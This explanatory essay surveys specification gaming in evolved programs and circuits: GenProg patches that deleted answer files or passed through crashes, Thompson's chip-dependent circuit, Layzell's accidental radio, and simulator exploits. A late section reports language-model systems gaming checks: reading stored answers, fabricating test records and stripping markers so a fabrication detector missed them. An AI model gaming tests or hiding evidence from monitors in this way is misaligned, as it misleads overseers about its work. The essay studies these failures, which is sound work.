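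Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill when they learn a new one. They evolved small networks to control an imaginary forager that met one item at a time and either ate it or ignored it. In the published experiment, each network had eight inputs that identified the item, two that signalled a reward after eating food or a punishment after eating poison, and one output that determined whether the forager ate. Eating everything or nothing scored 0.5, and a perfect forager scored 1.0.

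The researchers wanted the networks to learn during their lifetimes which items were poisonous. They randomised which items were safe, because evolution could otherwise have built the answer into the networks.

According to Lehman and colleagues, some high-scoring networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of the sensory input. Their success was "as if a blind person could identify poisonous mushrooms by color". A network that receives no information about which item is in front of it can't learn which items are poisonous, so the researchers could rule out the intended solution from the network's structure before they knew what it was doing instead.

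A closer analysis traced the cause to the order of the items, in which food and poison always alternated. The networks had learned to expect the opposite of their most recent reward. One simple rule that works this way is to ignore the next item after eating food, and otherwise to eat. A forager following this rule eats all the food, and its only mistake is eating the first item if that is poison.

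This rule can even score higher than real learning. In the published experiment, a lifetime had six seasons of five days, with four items a day, or 120 choices. The forager met four items in summer and a different four in winter, and half of each set were poisonous. If food and poison had alternated, the rule would have made at most one mistake and scored at least 119/120, or 0.99. A forager that learned by tasting each item once would have eaten four poisonous items and scored 116/120, or 0.97. Near-perfect scores have exposed other evolved programs, and one could have been a warning here too, but only to someone who had worked out how many mistakes a real learner had to make.

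A replay would have been less helpful because it would show a forager eating food and leaving poison alone, which is what the researchers wanted. An attentive viewer might notice that the forager's choices alternated, but a perfect forager's choices would too, because the food and poison alternated.

The researchers could also have mistaken the sparse networks for a success. They were testing whether penalizing networks for their connections would reduce forgetting, and in the published results the penalty cut the median number of connections from 82 to 35.5. They were therefore hoping for roughly this kind of network, one with few connections and a high score. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the almost empty networks came from runs with this penalty, but in such runs a small size would not have been suspicious by itself. The missing links to the inputs were much stronger evidence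 of a problem.

The published experiment solved the problem by presenting each day's two foods and two poisons in random order. Averaged over the six possible daily orders, the alternating rule gets 13 out of 24 choices right, a score of 0.54, which is hardly better than eating everything. The networks that were penalised for their connections reached a median of 0.94, so they must have been using what they sensed.

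### A heuristic that took the credit

Researchers can sometimes read a small network, and they can also read the rules in some older programs, such as Douglas Lenat's EURISKO from the early 1980s. EURISKO searched for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, and rated them by the value of the discoveries they had contributed to. As the story usually goes, one heuristic earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. A researcher who saw only the rating would think the heuristic was brilliant, but could find out where the credit came from by reading its text. Most versions of the story are short and second-hand, so they are a poor guide to how Lenat found out.

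### A question from the reviewers

Journal reviewers were the first to notice signs of another oddity in Avida. Lehman and colleagues report that a team had submitted an article on sexual reproduction and genome structure, and the reviewers pointed out that some of the data were unexpectedly bimodal, meaning that the values fell into two clusters. Further investigation showed that the clusters largely corresponded to genome length. In some populations the genomes were about as long as the ancestor's, which had 50 instructions, and in others they were about twice as long.

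The team already had the data, but an average can hide a pattern like this. If half the populations have genomes of 50 instructions and the other half have genomes of 100, the average is 75, a length that none of them has. A plot of the individual values shows both clusters. The reviewers could ask about the clusters without knowing how Avida organisms copy themselves.

The team knew that a genome could double in theory, but not why it would. The reason was the copying loop. In the ancestor, the loop copies one instruction and then checks whether it was the last in the genome. If a mutation puts a second "copy" instruction into the loop, the loop checks only after every two instructions it copies.

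In a genome of 50 instructions, this makes no difference, because the 25th pass ends on the last instruction. But Avida mutations can also add or remove instructions, as *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* explains, so a genome can end up with 51. After 25 passes, the organism has copied 50 instructions. On the 26th pass, it copies the 51st and then the first one again before the check. The latest instruction copied is not the last one in the genome, so the loop continues. It stops only when a pass ends on the last instruction, which happens after the organism has copied 102 instructions, or two complete genomes.

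The offspring therefore has 102 instructions. Because 102 is even, the offspring's own loop stops in the right place when it reproduces, and the length stays at 102. This would explain why the data showed two separate groups rather than a gradual spread of lengths.

It would be a stretch to call the doubling specification gaming, because nothing in the experiment required genomes to stay short. Lehman and colleagues compare it to genome duplication in nature. But the doubling could still have distorted the study's results. The study, part of Misevic's doctoral thesis *Digital Sex* (2006), compared sexual and asexual reproduction in 200 populations over more than 10,000 generations. Sexual organisms evolved longer genomes that were also more modular, with less overlap between the instructions for different traits. A doubled genome has more room to keep those instructions apart, so the doubling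 might have produced some of the modularity. An appendix to the thesis repeats the comparison, once with a reduced data set and once with genome doubling prevented.

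## Evolved programs with perfect scores

An Avida organism has no highest possible score, because it could always copy itself a little faster, but a program evolved to do one particular job usually has one, which it might get by passing every test. Researchers hope for a perfect score, so whether anyone investigates one depends a lot on how hard they thought the job was.

### A bomber that stopped without force

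In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineering researcher, evolved control programs for the gear that slows aircraft to a stop after they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but safely.

Feldt (1998) evolved 80 versions of the same controller and tested them on 10,000 cases to find out whether they failed in different ways. Critical systems sometimes run several versions of a program side by side, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. If three versions each fail in 1% of cases, independently of one another, a majority vote fails in only about 0.03%. If a shared flaw makes all three fail in the same cases, the vote fails in 1%.

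According to Lehman and colleagues, he expected evolution to need many generations. The first sign of a problem was that it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

The first suspicion was a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, but none turned up. The fault was in the physics simulator's calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable. Numbers in that calculation could grow too large for the computer's memory to hold, and they then rolled over to zero.

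An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the simulator multiplies the pressure by 256 to get the force, and stores the result in 16 bits, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. Anything larger loses its leading digits, and what remains is the remainder after division by 65,536:

| Pressure | True force | Stored force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,600 | 25,600 |
| 255 | 65,280 | 65,280 |
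| 256 | 65,536 | 0 |
| 257 | 65,792 | 256 |

When a controller raises the pressure from 255 to 256, the simulator goes from registering the most violent landing it can to registering the gentlest. Random programs can easily output very large numbers, while a good sequence of pressures takes many steps to evolve. This would explain why the perfect scores came so early.

(Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. Floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions, normally overflow to a special value for infinity. Rolling over to zero is typical of whole numbers.)

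The controllers seemed to brake the aircraft very efficiently, which is puzzling because an aircraft that feels no force should not slow down. Lehman and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Presumably the overflow corrupted the stress figure but not the calculation that slowed the aircraft. If so, an animation would have shown a bomber coming smoothly to rest, and only a plot of the drum pressures would have looked wrong.

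The exploit would also have worked against Feldt's purpose, because controllers that all relied on the same fault in the simulator would have failed together on a real ship. He later drew on the episode to propose that programmers could deliberately use evolution to search for bugs.

### A solution that looked too small

Babak Hodjat had a similar suspicion, but he was wrong. He was testing EC-Star, a platform that spreads artificial evolution over many computers, on a standard exercise called the multiplexer. A multiplexer has several data inputs and a few address inputs. The address inputs select one data input, and the program has to output its value.

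The system evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to do this correctly. The experimenters assumed that the solutions exploited a bug in the fitness calculation, and ran one on every possible combination of inputs, expecting to expose the bug. The solution got every case right, which confused them.

They found the answer by reading the code. The software applied the rules in a certain order, and the evolved rules depended on that order. For example, a simplified multiplexer with four data inputs needs eight rules if each has to be correct on its own. Each input needs two, such as "if the address is 1 and input 1 is on, output 1" and "if the address is 1 and input 1 is off, output 0". If the software tries the rules from the top and stops at the first that fits, five are enough. Four rules cover the cases where the chosen input is off, and the fifth is "otherwise, output 1". On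 its own, the fifth rule would be wrong half the time, but the software reaches it only when the chosen input is on, so its output is correct.

Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid solution, which seems right because the task did not require rules that work in any order. The suspicion was still reasonable, because the solution seemed to lack something the task required. Ellefsen's almost empty networks had given the same impression, and in that case it was correct.

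Hodjat's team could get a definite answer by testing every possible combination of inputs to the multiplexer. A multiplexer with three address inputs and eight data inputs has 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations, which a computer can test almost instantly. Ordinary software has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so programmers test a sample and hope the software also works on the rest.

### Repairs that passed the tests

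GenProg depends entirely on such samples. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico developed it from 2009 to repair software bugs automatically. It starts from a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes variants by deleting, copying or moving the program's existing code, and a variant's fitness is the number of tests it passes. The search ends when a variant passes them all.

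Lehman and colleagues describe three exploits. In one, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

The test also has to check that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, a requirement so obvious to a person that the testers left it out. Checking only that the output is as long as the input would rule out the empty list, but a program given 3, 1, 2 could still pass by returning 1, 1, 1. There is no record of how the testers noticed the empty list, although running the repaired program once on any input would have revealed it.

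In another project, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but someone read them and found that they were still clearly broken.

One of the programs deleted the files with the correct answers when it ran. With the files gone, the test function gave a perfect score to that program and to the other programs. For instance, a function that counts differing lines might find none if it has nothing to compare.

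The diagnosis is harder than it sounds because most of the programs with perfect scores had done nothing to earn them. Someone reading one of these programs would see that the bug was still there, but would find no trick in the code to explain the score. The explanation lay in a different program and in a folder that was now empty. The timing was a clue, because gradual improvement doesn't usually give many candidates perfect scores at once.

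The third exploit got around a limit on processor time, which the researchers had set to stop programs from running forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and they never reached the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

Several members of the GenProg team later described the general weakness in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues). They write that programmers design tests for colleagues who are trying to cooperate. A common kind of test runs the program and fails it if a known error message appears in the output, so a program that quits immediately without printing anything passes.

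They also describe the opposite of the deleted-files problem, in which good programs appear to fail. Some large programs generate part of their own code while they are being built or tested. A bad variant can leave damaged files behind that make every variant tested after it seem to fail. A good repair could be lost this way, with no implausibly high score to reveal the error.

### Re-examining 414 published repairs

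The people running the experiments found these exploits. The largest failure went unnoticed until outsiders re-examined the team's published results.

In 2012 the GenProg team reported a test on 105 defects in eight open-source programs, totaling 5.1 million lines of code and more than 10,000 tests. GenProg repaired 55 of the defects, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time. SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014) records that the work won a bronze medal at the 2012 Humies, a competition for evolutionary algorithms whose results rival those of people.

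Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT (2015) checked the repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They downloaded the published patches (GenProg's changes to the code) and the tests. They applied each patch, rebuilt the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. They then analysed the patches that passed to see which ones actually fixed the defect.

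| | Patches | Defects with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Published as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Correct output on all the original tests | 110 | 18 |
| Actually correct | 5 | 2 |

Nearly three quarters of the patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed. Two related systems, AE and RSRepair, did little better. Of 54 published patches from AE, 27 passed the tests and 3 were correct. Of 120 RSRepair patches that Qi and colleagues analysed, 44 passed and 4 were correct.

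### Why the original check missed it

Most of the false passes came from two of the eight programs, for different reasons.

The first was libtiff, a library for handling image files. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system, and by convention 0 means success. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only this code, not the image, so a patch that made the program stop early and report success would pass them. Of 155 libtiff patches, 137 gave wrong output on at least one test. As Qi and colleagues understood it, libtiff's developers had written these scripts, and the GenProg team had inherited the weakness.

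The second program was the interpreter for PHP, a programming language for websites. Its developers had written their test script in PHP, which is harmless as long as a working interpreter runs the script, but GenProg's software ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch could therefore change a test's result by breaking the test script.

The software also misread crashes. The status it received was a single number that combined the exit code with any crash signal. An ordinary failure with exit code 1 appeared as 256, and a crash from a memory error, which is signal 11 on Unix systems, appeared as 11. To extract the exit code, the software divided by 256 and dropped the remainder:

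ordinary failure: 256 ÷ 256 = 1, so reject the patch

crash: 11 ÷ 256 = 0, so accept the patch

A patch that damaged the interpreter badly enough to crash the test script thus counted as a repair, while one that let the script finish and report a failed test did not. Only 29 of the PHP patches really passed, and they covered 5 of the 28 PHP defects that GenProg had reportedly repaired. (Qi and colleagues give the total number of PHP patches as 196 in one place and 167 in another.)

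Better scripts would have caught these, but not the 105 patches that gave correct output on every test and were still wrong. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making it return early.

Deletion works because the tests don't cover everything the deleted code does. Suppose a safety check sometimes goes off when it shouldn't. One test triggers the false alarm, and no test includes a real danger. Removing the check makes the failing test pass without breaking any other test. Several patches removed checks in this way. One removed libtiff's protection against a certain kind of arithmetic overflow, which brought back a security hole that could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

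The fitness function also gave the search very little guidance. Most of the defects caused only one test to fail, so a faulty program with 78 tests starts with a score of 77, and the only better score is 78. A partial repair doesn't raise the score, so the search becomes close to random.

To find out how much evolution had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a much simpler system that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. It served much the same purpose as the Brute, which showed how far memory alone could go in Atari games. Both tested whether a system without the supposed skill could score as well as one with it, which would mean that the score didn't measure the skill.

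Qi and colleagues also corrected the test software, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The exploits were therefore not what had kept GenProg from finding correct repairs. Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg's small edits may not include a correct repair for most of these defects, or that its search was too inefficient to find one.

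### Clues that nobody followed up

Qi and colleagues write that they re-examined the patches because they wanted to understand what these systems could do and could find no systematic check of whether the patches were correct. They were not reacting to an odd score, since a success rate of 55 out of 105 was impressive but believable, much like the racing boat's 20% lead over human players.

Researchers had already noticed that GenProg made simple changes to repair defects that human programmers had repaired with complex ones, and they had looked for an explanation that assumed GenProg's repairs worked. Qi and colleagues answer that the defects required complex repairs and that the simple ones didn't work.

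In one study, programmers had also read patched programs and answered questions about them, and the researchers concluded that GenProg's patches were at least as easy to maintain as human ones. Qi and colleagues found no sign that any participant had thought a patch was wrong. The questions were about maintaining the code. A patch that deletes code leaves less to maintain, and someone can understand a short patch without asking whether it fixes the bug.

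The discovery depended on the GenProg team having published their patches, tests and software. Qi and colleagues also wanted to include PAR, another well-known system, but could not get its patches despite repeated requests.

### The GenProg team's reply

The nearest thing to a direct reply is the ManyBugs benchmark, an enlarged and revised set of defects. In the paper that presents it, Le Goues and colleagues thank Martin Rinard, one of the four MIT researchers, for finding and correcting problems in the defects. Their new rules require that no test accept a program that does something plainly degenerate, such as crashing on launch, and that the order in which candidates run not affect the results. On GenProg's *Experiments* page, the team now discourages use of the 2012 set and says that the newer one includes "important corrections".

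The corrections did not remove every weakness. Le Goues and colleagues kept PHP's own test framework to stay faithful to its developers, and say they worked around its limitations as well as they could. They warn that some tests may still hide degenerate behaviour. GenProg repaired 54 of 104 PHP defects in the new results, but "repaired" again meant that a patch passed the tests, and the researchers did not examine whether the patches were correct.

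A companion collection of small student programs offers a better safeguard. Each assignment has two sets of tests, one based on the instructions given to students and the other on the code of a model answer. A researcher can evolve a repair using one set and then test it on the other, which had no influence on the search.

Ten years later, members of the team defended their approach more broadly in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which looks back on a different GenProg paper from 2012. They accepted that tests can never capture everything a program should do. But they argued that the present standard of comparing a patch with the developer's own fix is probably too strict, and that deleting code can be a sensible repair.

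One of their examples is a bug in OpenLDAP, a directory server, that let an attacker disable the server. GenProg removed the faulty loop, so the server could handle only tags numbered up to 127. The developers' fix has no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so nobody would notice the difference. In another case, GenProg closed a security hole in a web server by disabling some text replacements. When the team replayed 12,000 past requests to PHP pages, the share with different results was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

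The argument has some force, because someone whose server is under attack at night may gladly give up a rarely used feature. The original idea was in any case to show programmers the patches as suggestions. Qi and colleagues concede something similar, since they found that even wrong patches often point to the lines that need changing.

This argument addresses only part of the gap in the 2015 figures, though. It could make the drop from 110 patches to 5 less steep, although Qi and colleagues had a failing test for every patch they called wrong and did not reject patches merely for differing from the developer's version. The argument does not apply to the drop from 414 to 110, because the excluded patches gave wrong answers on GenProg's own tests. Le Goues and colleagues do not discuss that drop.

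### When a language model writes the changes

Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose changes to a program, whereas GenProg made changes at random. An automatic score still determines which versions survive, and the same kinds of exploit have reappeared.

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The company claimed that some common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders ran the published code and reported that one of the most impressive programs was about three times slower than the standard version. It had apparently passed the correctness check without doing the calculation, by reading the correct answer from memory where the evaluation software had left it. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way around the check. As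 with GenProg, outsiders discovered the problem by rerunning published results, but this time it took only days, because a hundredfold speed-up is much harder to believe than a 52% success rate.

Sakana also worked with researchers at the University of British Columbia, including Jeff Clune, on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant that rewrites its own code. The developers found that it sometimes claimed to have run tests it had never run, and wrote a false record of the results. They gave it the task of reducing these fabrications and scored it with a detector that searched its records for certain markers. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detector missed the fabrications that remained. The developers say they caught this because they could read the history the system keeps of every change. The case resembles that of the deleted answer files, except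 that here the evidence was missing from the program's own records.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, exploited loopholes in how a problem was set up instead of solving it. Some loopholes came from relying on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. Others came from verifiers that checked a condition only at separate points instead of across a whole range of numbers. The paper's conclusions describe these weaknesses in general terms and do not explain how any of them was first noticed.

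The trouble with separate points is easy to reproduce. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Consider

f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(10πx)

At every point the verifier checks, the sine is zero and the function equals 0.1, so the function passes. Halfway between two points, it equals −0.9. Checking at every hundredth would catch this function but miss the same function with 100π in place of 10π. A search that gets more reward for functions of this kind will keep finding ones that fail between the checked points, however close together those points are.

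A graph drawn from the verifier's points would show a flat line at 0.1, so a person would be fooled too. A stricter verifier would also limit how steep the function may be. If the slope never exceeds L and the points are a distance h apart, every number is within h/2 of a checked point, so the function cannot fall more than Lh/2 below its value at that point. With points a tenth apart and a slope of at most 1, any function above 0.05 at every point is positive everywhere. The function above has slopes of up to 10π, or about 31, so it would need to exceed 1.57 at each point to pass.

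## Circuits and robot controllers that failed when moved

An electronic circuit's behavior depends partly on its temperature, its power supply and the piece of silicon it occupies, and a robot's movement depends partly on the floor. If these conditions stay the same throughout an experiment, a circuit or controller can come to rely on them without lowering its score, and researchers may discover this only when they move it.

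### A circuit that suited one corner of one chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of small cells. Software can set what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, let evolution design a circuit directly on such a chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes this as the first experiment of its kind.

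Thompson used a genome of 1,800 bits to configure a corner of 10 by 10 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor to time the signal, but he allowed neither. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle lasts 0.1 milliseconds for the faster tone and 1 millisecond for the slower one. Even the shorter cycle is more than 20,000 times as long as a cell's reaction time. Many people expected the experiment to fail.

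Thompson played each circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, and measured its average output. Apart from scaling, the score was

| average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |

This formula could reward a useless circuit. A square wave is high for half the time whatever its frequency, so a circuit that passes its input straight to its output should score zero. But the measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones, so these circuits scored a little above zero, and evolution did not progress beyond them. Thompson corrected this by multiplying the readings for the two tones by constants that differ by about 0.7%, chosen so that a plain wire scored zero. He does not say how he noticed the problem.

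Thompson gave the length of the whole experiment as two to three weeks, during which he worked on another project. This fits the testing time, since 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, at five seconds per circuit, take about 14.5 days. An oscilloscope, which draws voltage against time, stayed connected to the output throughout, and he photographed its screen at several stages.

After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, it was producing waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect in the photograph, and the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

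The finished circuit looked less suspicious than its ancestors. Their odd waveforms showed that the cells were not working as ordinary logic gates, which switch cleanly between 0 and 1. The score rewarded a clean digital signal, so the final circuit produced one, but an observer could not tell from that output how the circuit worked.

### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and removed from his diagram everything that had no path to the output. That left about half of the cells and wires. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell frozen and tried another.

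Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of these had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of them in the top-left corner only added a few unwanted pulses, or a short delay when the tone changed. Freezing another at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance, although that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis found that they all lay on or next to the paths of signals whose timing was critical.

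The automatic search almost missed some of these cells. Freezing any one cell in the top-left corner lowered the score by less than the program could detect, but freezing them all did noticeable damage. In these cases Thompson froze cells by hand and watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for spikes too rare to show up in the averaged score.

### Heat, cold and a new address

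During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. Thompson heated it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When the chip was hot, its output for the faster tone occasionally dropped from 5 volts to 0 for a moment. When it was cold, the opposite happened with the slower tone. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it had evolved in, and Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more.

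The unconnected cells made Thompson wonder whether the circuit would work on another chip of the same model, since no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He first loaded the final population onto a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit performed worse there.

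These losses are milder than the circuit's reputation suggests. The circuit still worked after being moved across the chip, and the move barely affected a closely related circuit. Later tests on a different chip of the same model also found worse performance, so the circuit depended on its original chip to some extent but was not useless elsewhere.

Even after much more analysis, researchers only partly understood the cause. The circuit's output settled within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each pulse, at a level that depended on the pulse's length, yet every part they could monitor had been inactive during the pulse. A computer simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Something in the original chip was tracking time, possibly a stray capacitance that slowly gained or lost charge.

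Thompson had deliberately let evolution use whatever physics the chip offered, and the final circuit did its task under the conditions in which he had tested it, so calling it an exploit would be unfair. The plain wire is a better example of specification gaming, because it earned points without distinguishing between the tones. To evolve circuits that worked under a wider range of conditions, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's quirks would then lose points on the others.

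### The oscillator that was a radio

Other researchers at Sussex soon found that a circuit could depend on objects outside it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. He connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches and used artificial evolution to find a way to wire them together. The circuit had to oscillate at 25 kilohertz without capacitors.

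When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, evolution made no headway, since a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. This was a shaping reward, like the one for lifting the Lego brick. The fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, and k a constant. The equipment took 20 frequency readings over two milliseconds, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of them. Their ratio rewards a steady frequency. If f was 60 hertz or less, the circuit received only a.

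Layzell chose the 60-hertz limit to avoid rewarding a circuit for picking up hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 hertz. So he had foreseen that a circuit might get its signal from the room, but guarded against only one source.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits achieved high fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. Their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The circuits had used the printed metal tracks on the board as an aerial.

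Two milliseconds was too short to tell a radio from an oscillator. Suppose the received signal varies between 24 and 26 kilohertz during the readings and averages 25. The last bracket in the formula then has its highest possible value, and the ratio is 24/26, or 0.92. The circuit gets 92% of the available reward for frequency without generating any oscillation, even if the signal disappears a second later.

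The first sign came from an oscilloscope, which showed a weak, wandering signal where the score had implied a steady one. To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an input that draws almost no current. A further test confirmed that these circuits had such an input. When someone held a hand near one of them, its output voltage rose and stayed high, and it fell again if the person touched earth. Bird and Layzell do not describe switching off the computers, which would have been the most direct test, and they write only that the circuits "seem" to have amplified radio signals.

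The radio was clearly an exploit if the aim was an oscillator. Bird and Layzell were still pleased with it, because they were interested in how organisms acquire new senses, and evolution had produced a sensor that nobody had specified.

### When the instrument is part of the circuit

In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected to them, so observing them hid the problem. The oscilloscope had been providing a path to 0 volts. To check this, Layzell simulated a circuit with an ordinary resistance in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked.

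Even an expert watching the oscilloscope could not have detected this dependence, because the circuit produced a good signal whenever the measuring equipment was connected. The researchers had to change the circuit's surroundings to expose it, in this case by removing that equipment.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When Layzell loaded such a circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, so it did not need the iron as the radio had needed the computers. But it failed if he set the board's switches in a different order. The circuit apparently depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, and the small disturbance from the iron was enough to upset it.

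Replacing transistors with nominally identical ones also shifted the oscillators' frequency by as much as 30%, so a 25-kilohertz oscillator might run anywhere between 17.5 and 32.5 kilohertz. These circuits did oscillate, so they lacked robustness but had not gamed the specification.

### Robots that needed the wrong amount of noise

Evolution on real hardware avoids errors in simulated physics, but robot researchers often cannot use it because testing thousands of controllers on a robot takes too long and wears the robot out. They instead evolve controllers in a simulator and move the best ones to the robot, so the reality gap is a problem for every controller they evolve.

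In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how the gap depends on noise, the small random variation in a robot's sensors and motors. They built a simulator from careful measurements of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. In one task the robot had to move around an arena without hitting anything, and in the other it had to approach a desk lamp. They ran evolution five times per task at each of three noise levels: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and double that amount.

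The researchers then watched each of the 30 evolved controllers in simulation and on the robot. They gave it one mark out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, after repeated testing, and another for how closely the robot's behaviour matched. The average marks were:

| Task | Noise in simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
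| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best results on every measure. The evidence is limited because each average covers five controllers and the researchers assigned the scores themselves. The pattern is easier to understand from two individual controllers than from the averages.

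One robot controller evolved in a noise-free simulation to avoid obstacles. It scored well by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which took it round and round the arena without a collision. No real robot turns exactly 90 degrees every time. On the Khepera robot, the small errors added up, and the robot drifted off its path and ran into things. The controller could not detect obstacles on one side, which had not mattered in simulation.

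The researchers had given this controller only 4 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation, though it did well on the fitness test. Each fitness evaluation consisted of two trials from random starting positions. Jakobi and colleagues write that evolution without noise favoured "hit or miss" strategies, which do extremely well from some positions and extremely badly from others. With more trials in the simulator, the researchers could therefore have had some warning before moving the controller to the robot.

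The other controller, a light-seeker, failed with much less warning. It had evolved with double noise and scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation, but only 2 for how well that behaviour matched the real robot's. On the robot, it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

The controller used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot directly faced the lamp, the light reaching both sensors was slightly too faint for the controller to respond. In the simulator, exaggerated noise sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors had too little noise for this to happen often enough.

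A rough calculation shows how much the noise level can matter. Suppose the threshold lies two standard deviations of the real noise above the sensor reading, and the noise follows a bell curve. Doubling the noise puts the threshold only one standard deviation away:

real noise: 0.023 × 0.023 ≈ 0.0005

double noise: 0.159 × 0.159 ≈ 0.025

The robot gets a push when both sensors cross the threshold in the same update. With ten updates a second, this happens about every 4 seconds in simulation and about every 3 minutes on the real robot. A trial lasted 20 seconds.

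A replay of the simulation would have shown the robot finding its way to the lamp a little unsteadily, but not that the unsteadiness drove it forward. The researchers put a marked disc on the Khepera, filmed it from above and drew its path to compare with the simulated one. They found the first sign of the problem and part of the diagnosis by looking, but only after they had moved the controller to the real robot.

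### An exploited flaw or an ordinary error

A controller can do worse on the real robot than in simulation without having exploited anything, because every simulator is inaccurate and picking the highest score favours controllers whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 controllers would walk an average of 50 centimetres on a real robot, with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator adds a random error to each result, with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. The controller with the best simulated score would be expected to walk about 96 centimetres in the simulator but about 73 on the robot. On average, half of its simulated lead comes from walking better and half from error in its favour. A controller picked at random would, on average, walk as far on the robot as in the simulator.

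In this example no controller does anything strange, and the best one is still a good choice. An exploit, by contrast, makes sense only when the flaw is present. As with Sims's twitching swimmers, we can test for an exploit by correcting the suspected flaw and scoring the same controller in the simulator again. If the friction was slightly wrong, a sound walking gait should lose only a little speed when it is corrected, whereas the swimmers should barely move without their error. By this test, the robot that relied on exact turns and the light-seeker that relied on double noise were both exploiting flaws, although the flaw was the wrong amount of randomness and not a mistake in the code.

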